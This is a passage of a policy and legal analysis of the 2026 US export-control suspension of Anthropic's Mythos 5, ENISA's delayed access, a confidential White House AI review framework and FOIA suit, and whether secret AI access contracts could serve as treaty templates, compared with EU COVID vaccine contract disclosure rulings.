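Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. Under US export regulations, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, can use such a letter to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's essay calls the citation of § 744.22 odd, because the order did not identify any military-intelligence use and applied to all foreign nationals, which would include a French analyst at ENISA.

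The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user receives answers to prompts but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that would let someone run a copy. The essay notes that US regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice known as distillation. The essay counters that regulators exempt ordinary compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

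Rozenshtein considered the government's position more plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But he doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign use. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

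The courts may not resolve the matter soon. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

### Partial release and ENISA's long wait

In a second letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Lutnick concluded that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the text quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the letter covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Reuters and Axios also saw the letter, but the names on the list are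 not public, and ENISA was presumably not among them.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. The next day the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public on 10 September, when Regnier announced that the agency was testing the model (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The agency did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber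 and GPT-6-Astra.

The dates do not support blaming the whole delay on the American order. Its export controls were in force for only 18 of the 101 days between the first report of the offer on 1 June and the announcement of access on 10 September. The conditions of access were unsettled before the order and evidently remained so after it ended. The order also named Mythos 5, which did not yet exist when the offer was reported, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Anthropic could therefore perhaps have supplied the older Mythos Preview in June if the two sides had agreed on terms. American officials may also have objected informally after 30 June, as they reportedly had in April, but no public evidence shows this.

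No later announcement appears to give the terms of ENISA's access, including the price, the duration, what Anthropic can see and whether ENISA will get newer versions. The European Commission (2026) has promised to work with ENISA on a European blueprint for "structured access" to advanced AI for cybersecurity. It also called for "clear and transparent conditions" for access to the most advanced systems, and publishing the conditions ENISA accepted would be a useful step toward that.

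### Termination by a government outside the contract

Legion's contract with Anthropic did little to help it when Anthropic's home government intervened. The American company, which also employed developers in Canada, said in its complaint against the US government that it had a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It did not sue Anthropic, which it said "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" (TechRadar, *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*).

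ENISA would have had the same problem if it had signed before 12 June, whatever notice period its contract set, because Commerce had no agreement with ENISA and owed it no notice, explanation or hearing. The US government had been Anthropic's customer in the Pentagon dispute, but here it ended others' access to a product it was not buying.

According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

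Some Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off their technology at will. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes that interpretation. The models also became unavailable in the United States, and the ban on foreigners was probably a side effect of using export law, the only tool immediately available. This account of the motive is fair, but a government that depends on a model for its cyber defence loses the service whether or not Washington meant to target it.

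In its statement on the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wanted Congress to set standards for when officials may use this power. Foreign governments should therefore expect the United States to keep some power to suspend models. Published grounds and an appeal would make that power more predictable.

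### The review framework the White House kept private

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told agencies to create a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. Under the framework, a developer would give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days. "Trusted partners" could then have it before the general public.

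The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but a legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that declines risks unwelcome attention from national security officials. The June suspension made that risk seem more plausible.

The government became involved before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI also agreed privately in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

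On 4 August White House staff presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had decided to share the details only with participants, which left allied governments unsure what it contained. An official told reporters that the material was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

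Critics worried about competition as well as accountability. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a coalition letter arguing that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them at the expense of smaller and open-source developers (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). In August a group of senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days and called for Congress and the administration to develop public rules together (Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

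### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed freedom-of-information requests with four agencies on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, the companies involved and the framework's legal authority. They also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which companies and the government coordinate on software vulnerabilities. They did not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

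No agency had produced a record by 1 September, and Protect Democracy sued (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*). The Office, part of the White House, coordinates cyber policy. Two weeks later the parties filed a narrowed request covering the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for both programmes, and the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies.

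The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a little-known website, published the most detailed public account, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and index. The Information separately reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* after receiving the letter.

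| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemptions 1, 4 and 5 cover classified, commercial and deliberative material. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that statute.

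The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later. The argument about deliberation looks weak for a completed framework that officials had already presented to outside companies, though Exemption 5 also covers presidential communications and legal advice. The argument is stronger for the draft order, the only record the government identified as showing the framework's legal authority. That draft predates the signed executive order by nine days, so it may not describe the authority officials rely on today.

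Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November. A judge could still order the government to release some passages, as happens in many such cases.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

The government said it withheld the 28 trusted-partner records because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director. This suggests a rough procedure in which a company proposes customers, officials decide which of them may have the model early, and the company receives the result by email. The index does not show how officials decide.

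There are reasonable arguments for keeping the names secret. Companies usually treat customer lists as confidential, and a list of early users would help someone trying to steal access to a powerful cyber model. Neither argument justifies keeping the selection criteria secret. Publishing a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure, for example, would not identify any of them.

The criteria might be in the seven-page framework. If they are in another document, the narrowed request may have missed it, because the request covered only records identifying the partners, not the rules for selecting them. Perhaps nobody has written the criteria down.

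For other governments, the main question is whether a foreign public body can be a trusted partner. The withheld records run to 17 September, a week after the announcement about ENISA, so they could show whether the US government cleared the agency. They could equally show that ENISA's access was unrelated to the framework. It is also unclear whether a partner can lose its status and, if so, whether it would receive notice or a chance to object.

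### The earlier testing agreements

The US government had arranged early access to models before, for a narrower purpose. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after public release, for testing and joint safety research. The announcement summarised the agreements without reproducing them. It is unclear whether the signed texts, or those of any later agreements, have since become public.

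The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In June 2026, Senator Budd asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are correct, the public lost access to the findings as well as the terms of the agreements. Britain's published memorandum with Google DeepMind shows that a government can disclose the outline of a testing arrangement without disclosing the tests.

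Testing access would be a poor substitute for what ENISA sought, because an institute that tests a model for dangerous capabilities may have no right to use it afterwards to protect a hospital's network.

### Disclosure status of the four terms

| Term | ENISA's access to Mythos | US review framework | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Press report for Glasswing rates; ENISA's price not found in public | Not found in public | Whether ENISA pays commercial rates |
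| Data handling | Press report that the talks covered Anthropic's view of EU systems; agreed terms not found in public | Not found in public; framework withheld | What Anthropic can see and keep, and how the US government handles models under review |
| Exclusivity | Party's summary, by implication: ENISA also has OpenAI models | Official text for the government's exclusive access of up to 30 days; partner list withheld | Who qualifies as a trusted partner, and whether foreign governments can |
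| Termination | ENISA's clause not found in public; press publication of the 12 June suspension letter | Not found in public; framework withheld | On what grounds the US may suspend a model again, and whether users would get notice |

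## Whether an agreement with confidential terms can serve as a treaty model

ENISA can use Mythos 5 and thousands of people in Malta can use ChatGPT Plus, but a government that wanted the same arrangement could not read either agreement. This secrecy may do little harm to the parties, who know what they signed, but it is a bigger problem for a treaty under which states would forgo developing frontier AI in return for access to it. Each state would give up its own programme relying on the treaty's terms, and other states would decide whether to join partly by whether suppliers kept their promises.

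### What a template must let outsiders do

An agreement can serve as a treaty template if a state outside it can do four things:

- state the obligation: who owes what to whom, in what quantity and until when;
- observe delivery, by counting or measuring something;
- recognise a breach, which requires knowing the permitted excuses as well as the obligation;
- know who may lawfully end the access, so that it can tell a permitted termination from a broken promise.

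These tests are stricter than an ordinary purchase needs, because a ministry that buys the wrong software can change supplier the next year. But a state that has cancelled its data centres and lost its AI researchers under a treaty cannot easily go back, a danger Dennis and colleagues warned of.

### Ten years of the best model

Suppose a treaty said, "The supplier shall provide access to its best generally available model for ten years." A minister could present this as an achievement, but nobody could check whether the supplier was complying.

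The clause needs to specify a test for "best", because one of the supplier's models may lead at programming and another at translation. Without a test, the supplier can pick whichever is cheaper to run. "Generally available" narrows the promise further by excluding restricted models. In June 2026, a state would have received Fable 5 under this clause, even if it needed the restricted Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own networks. A supplier could also move all its strongest models into restricted programmes and still comply with the clause while the treaty state fell years behind.

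The clause does not specify usage limits. If a million people each send 20 requests a day, the country needs 20 million requests a day. A supplier could allow only one million, or one per person, and still claim to provide access.

A high price can also reduce access. At a hypothetical price of one cent per request, 20 million requests a day would cost $73 million a year. At ten cents, they would cost $730 million, which might force a small country to stop using the service even if no one suspended its access. A cap such as "no more than any other government pays" would help in principle, but the recipient could not tell whether the supplier was honouring it unless someone could see the other governments' prices.

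Terms on interruptions are also missing. Drafters might add a promise of 99% availability, but its effect would depend on the measurement period. A promise measured over ten years would allow a blackout of 36 days in a row, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, compared with about seven hours if measured over a month. It is also unclear whether a suspension like the one in June 2026 would put the supplier in breach.

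A version that outsiders could check would be longer:

> On every day of the ten years, the supplier shall offer the recipient's approved users the model that scores highest on the tests in Annex A among all models it supplies to any customer. It shall process up to 20 million requests a day at no more than the price in Annex B. It may suspend the service only to stop an attack on it or to comply with a written order from its home government, and shall send the reason to the treaty secretariat within 24 hours.

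Even this would need an accompanying promise from the home government, which might agree to publish the grounds for suspension orders, limit their length and allow appeals. Someone would also have to update the tests in Annex A, since models would probably score almost perfectly on any fixed test long before the ten years were up. But an outsider could apply all four tests using the text, the annexes and the suspension notices.

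### The argument that secrecy defeats the purpose

A government that wants a deal like Malta's can copy the course, which is public, but it has to guess at OpenAI's obligations. Outsiders can compare California's discount on Claude with the federal government's, but not the notice OpenAI owes Malta with the notice Anthropic owes ENISA. If ENISA lost access to Mythos, they could not tell whether Anthropic had broken a promise, used a contractual right or obeyed an order.

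When terms are confidential, states may judge agreements by announcements, which parties write to impress, or by press reports as inaccurate as the one about free ChatGPT Plus in the UAE. A state that mistook the terms in such a report for typical ones might reject a better offer, or accept one that sounded impressive but that the supplier could withdraw at will.

Secrecy also weakens the main thing that would make a supplier keep its word. A small state can rarely force a foreign company to do anything, so it relies on the company's fear of losing other customers. Suppose the supplier would gain *G* by cutting off one recipient, perhaps because it could sell the computing capacity elsewhere. There are *n* other states, each of which would cost it *L* in lost business if it recognised a breach, and *p* is the probability that they do recognise it. A supplier that cares only about money keeps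 its promise when:

*p* × *n* × *L* > *G*

If there are 20 other states, the loss from each is $10 million and the gain is $100 million, *p* must exceed one half. If the terms are confidential, the supplier can always reply that the contract allowed the cut-off, and *p* falls. The model is crude because states would not all react alike, but the same reasoning applies to a home government that values its reputation as a reliable partner.

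### The EU's vaccine contracts

The European Union bought guaranteed access to a scarce technology on partly secret terms in 2020 and 2021, when the European Commission signed contracts for COVID-19 vaccines on behalf of the member states. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), the Commission described the arrangement as an "insurance policy", under which governments took on some of the industry's risk and were assured of affordable access to any vaccine that worked. An access treaty would be a similar bargain, except that part of what states gave in return would be restraint.

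In January 2021 six members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked for the contracts. The Commission published redacted versions, and by February 2022 it had released parts of 13 documents. The MEPs pointed out that the prices and three complete contracts had already leaked, but the Commission kept its redactions, and the General Court later agreed that a leak creates no right of access. *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2026) describes a parallel request by two lawyers on behalf of 86,000 petitioners. In July 2024 the court ruled partly for the applicants in both disputes.

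EU institutions may withhold text that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The court required the Commission to explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" cause such harm, and to show that the risk was foreseeable rather than hypothetical. The Commission also had to reach its own view instead of simply accepting a company's objection. In the MEPs' case, the redactions fared as follows:

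| Redacted provisions | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and advance payments | Secrecy upheld | They could reveal pricing strategies while companies negotiated with other buyers |
| Delivery schedules | Secrecy upheld | They could reveal a company's capacity and strategy |
| Companies' liability for breach, termination or suspension | Secrecy upheld | It could reveal costs and the financial risks a company had accepted |
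| Indemnification (member states' promise to reimburse damages) | Secrecy annulled | The Commission showed no foreseeable harm |
| Donations and resales | Secrecy annulled | The Commission had not explained the redactions |
| Definitions of "best reasonable efforts" and "wilful misconduct" | Secrecy annulled | The Commission had not explained the redactions |

This is a discouraging precedent for an access guarantee. The court let the Commission withhold much of what a third state would need to know: how many doses a company owed, when it owed them and what it would pay if it failed to deliver. The Commission had blacked out the volume and frequency of deliveries in seven of the 13 documents. The victories on definitions and donations may not last either, because the Commission lost for giving no reasons and could perhaps redact the same passages again if it gave adequate reasons.

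A later request for disclosure might do better. The court judged the redactions as of February 2022, when the information was less than two years old and the parties were still carrying out most of the contracts. The MEPs argued that by autumn 2022 AstraZeneca and CureVac no longer minded disclosure, but the court held that this came too late to affect the decision.

The Commission appealed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, heard the case on 4 March 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Rule of law?’ European Commission defies court order* (2026). In June one of its advocates general, Athanasios Rantos, advised the judges to reject the appeal, which concerned the indemnification clauses and the names of the negotiators. He reasoned that the clauses affect who reimburses a company that is liable to an injured person, not when it is liable, according to the Court of Justice of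 the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who were then beginning their deliberations. Almost five and a half years had passed since the MEPs first asked for the contracts, more than half the term of a ten-year access guarantee.

One vaccine contract led to a finding of breach. AstraZeneca was due to deliver 300 million doses by the end of September 2021 but fell behind, according to Agence Europe's *Court recognises AstraZeneca’s violations of advance purchase agreement with European Commission* (2021). The Commission and the member states sought interim measures in a Belgian court. In June 2021 the court found that the company had failed to make its "best reasonable efforts", according to EU Reporter's *Belgian court finds AstraZeneca should have used UK production to meet EU*. AstraZeneca had reserved its Oxford production for Britain,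 although the EU contract explicitly referred to that site. The ruling required the company to deliver 80.2 million doses by the end of September or pay a penalty.

Anyone could count the doses that arrived, but the dispute was about the meaning of "best reasonable efforts". The Commission had blacked out the definition of that same phrase in two of the Pfizer-BioNTech contracts, so an outsider could not have told from the published text whether a shortfall in Pfizer's deliveries was a breach.

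### Replies to the argument from secrecy

Supporters of confidentiality can answer that treaty negotiators would read the existing agreements in private and, if suppliers permitted it, copy and compare the terms without publishing them. This would work for price, because a state needs to know that its own price is fair but others do not need the figure. It would also work for some data handling terms, such as the security measures that protect classified prompts. It would not work for termination terms, because a state still deciding whether to join would not know how secure its access would be against termination, and a reader bound to secrecy could not warn anyone. The same limit would apply to the Maltese MP whom the government invited to view the OpenAI agreement in confidence. Exclusivity terms raise the same difficulty, since a prospective member would want to know whether joining tied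 it to one supplier.

A second reply is that outsiders can observe delivery without seeing the contract, which is easier with AI than with most goods. A monitor could send the model the same 1,000 test questions every day through an ordinary account and record how many it answered correctly. If the score were normally 90%, chance alone would rarely move it by more than about two percentage points. A sudden drop to 70% would probably mean that the supplier had substituted a weaker model or changed the model's settings. The monitor could also record outages, response times and the price on each invoice.

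But the reply fails for data handling, because the monitor could not see whether the supplier had kept the questions, let its staff read them or trained on them. It also fails for exclusivity, because observers cannot tell whether a government that uses one supplier is bound to it or prefers it. It holds only partly for termination. Everyone would notice if access were cut off, but, as with the vaccines, they would need the agreement's text to know whether that was a breach.

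Drafters could also ignore the existing agreements and write a treaty afresh, and they could probably produce most of the wording. For data handling and exclusivity, they could borrow from public material, including the ban on training and the rules on exporting files in GSA's draft clause. For price, they could write a formula. Termination is harder because the public cannot read the full conditions under which an AI company may cut off any of the governments discussed above. Drafters could invent conditions but would not know whether any supplier had ever accepted similar ones. A new text would also have no record of performance, so its supporters could no longer cite Malta or ENISA as evidence that guaranteed access works. Companies would still have to deliver the service under their own contracts, whose terms could also be confidential.

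The last reply is that publishing prices could end discounts, because other customers would demand the same ones. The General Court took this concern seriously in the case of vaccines, which companies were then negotiating to sell to buyers around the world. The American deals are evidence against it, since OpenAI and Anthropic advertised their discounts, though a percentage off a list price that can change commits them to less than a fixed price would. The reply is reasonable for price, at least while a contract is new, but it does not justify hiding the other three terms.

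### Existing duties to publish

Some of this secrecy would be unlawful if the agreements were treaties. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. A state guaranteed access would therefore have a strong reason to register the treaty, and either party can do so alone.

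Article 102 does not cover contracts between states and companies. It also does not cover non-binding memoranda between states. In the Anglo-Iranian Oil case of 1952, the International Court of Justice treated an oil concession that Iran had granted to a British company as a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, rejecting Britain's argument that it was also a treaty between the two states. The case was about the court's jurisdiction rather than registration, but by the same reasoning Malta's agreement with OpenAI is not a treaty.

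The United States has a broader law, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972. A 2022 amendment requires the Secretary of State to send Congress each month the text of new international agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments". The State Department must also publish most of them, generally within 120 days. A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could significantly affect US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing.

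That second route has worked at least once. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee asked for the text of arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the Secretary of State included the diplomatic notes in his May report, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gregory Meeks, who asked for the UAE texts in August 2026, holds the equivalent post in the House. A written request from him to the Secretary would bring a non-binding US–UAE framework under the Act even if the State Department considered it insignificant.

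The Act also addresses missing annexes by defining the "text" of an agreement to include side letters and implementing arrangements that the parties concluded together with it (U.S. Code, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*). The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must audit the State Department's compliance and publish the results.

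The gaps are large, though. The Act's definition of a qualifying instrument excludes non-binding arrangements made under the authority of the Pentagon, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Agreements that contain classified information or anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act need not be published, so one confidential price could keep a whole agreement off the department's website. A requester could still seek the rest of the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an agency's failure to follow the rules gives nobody grounds to sue.

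Company contracts mostly fall outside this law as well. Under the same rules, the parties to an international agreement must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and an agreement governed solely by one country's domestic law does not count. The definition of a non-binding instrument is wider and includes arrangements with "foreign entities, including non-state actors". A non-binding memorandum between the US government and an Emirati company could therefore qualify, but an ordinary purchase contract could not, because it creates legal rights. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI are also excluded because OpenAI is not foreign. The law does not cover Malta's agreement because the US government is not a party.

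Treaty drafters could close much of this gap by attaching the supply contract to the treaty as an annex. The states would then have to register the contract with the United Nations as part of the treaty. The US government would also have to treat it as part of the treaty text under American law, though that law's exemptions from publication would still apply.

### What each remedy would let a third state check

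Governments that want some confidentiality have several ways to open an agreement partially. They differ in how much they would help a state that is not a party:

| Remedy | State the obligation | Observe delivery | Recognise a breach | Know who may end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard clauses with confidential prices | Yes, except for price | No | Only if the breach is visible from outside | Yes |
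| Inspection by legislators or auditors | Only what the inspectors may report | Only what the inspectors may report | Yes, if they can publish findings and the state trusts them | Only what the inspectors may report |
| Deposit with an international body | Only if the body may open the text | No | Only if the body may rule on a dispute | Only if the body may open the text |
| Public reporting of delivery | No | Yes | Not without the clauses | No, but it can see who did end access |

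Standard clauses are the easiest remedy, because governments would write them once and suppliers would know in advance what the public would see. The parties to a particular agreement may change the clauses, but publishing a list of the changes would solve this. If a contract followed the standard exactly, one line saying so would be enough.

An inspection can establish facts that a published clause cannot, such as whether a supplier deleted prompts on time. An auditor could also check a supplier's promise that no other government pays less, and publish whether it was kept without revealing a price. But third states have to trust a summary, which can mislead. The MEPs in the vaccine case cited a report by the EU's auditors as showing that the indemnification clauses were the same in every contract. The General Court of the European Union, which had ordered the Commission to hand over the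 full texts, found that the clauses differed in their exceptions, scope and arrangements for handling claims.

Legislators are less reliable inspectors because what they see depends on the government. The European Commission maintained that it had given the European Parliament full information about the vaccine contracts, according to Protothema's *EU Commission’s response to the European Court on COVID vaccine transparency* (2024), yet members of that parliament had gone to court to obtain the text. Auditors with a legal right to documents would be in a stronger position.

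Depositing the signed text with an international body would mainly establish which version is authentic. On the day of signing, the body could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Anyone who later obtained the complete file could check it against the code. Such a check would have quickly shown whether the OpenAI document with "minimal refusal rates" was a draft. The body could also publish a separate code for each clause, so that a party could reveal one clause and prove it genuine without revealing the rest. It would first need to add random characters to each clause, so that no one could guess a short one, such as "90 days' notice", and confirm the guess against the code.

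A supplier could easily report on delivery, since it already records usage and outages. A monthly report might list the models offered, the requests processed, the hours of interruption and the reason for each suspension. An independent monitor would have to check some of this information, because a supplier in breach has a motive to describe an outage as maintenance.

No single remedy passes all four tests, but published standard clauses and delivery reports complement each other well. The clauses would set out the obligation and who may end access, and the reports would cover delivery. A third state could spot most breaches by comparing the two. Auditors could check the confidential price and the handling of data. Suppliers could still keep the price secret, which they have the best reason to do, but they could no longer justify a cut-off by citing a clause that nobody else can read.

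Governments would have to negotiate all this before they sign. The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen loses key transparency case on Covid-19 vaccine contracts* reports that when the Commission lost in 2024, it defended its redactions partly by citing legal requirements in the contracts, and warned that disclosure could lead to damages claims at taxpayers' expense. A government that has already promised confidentiality may have to pay to get out of it, or wait until the contract is so old that the supplier no longer minds disclosure.
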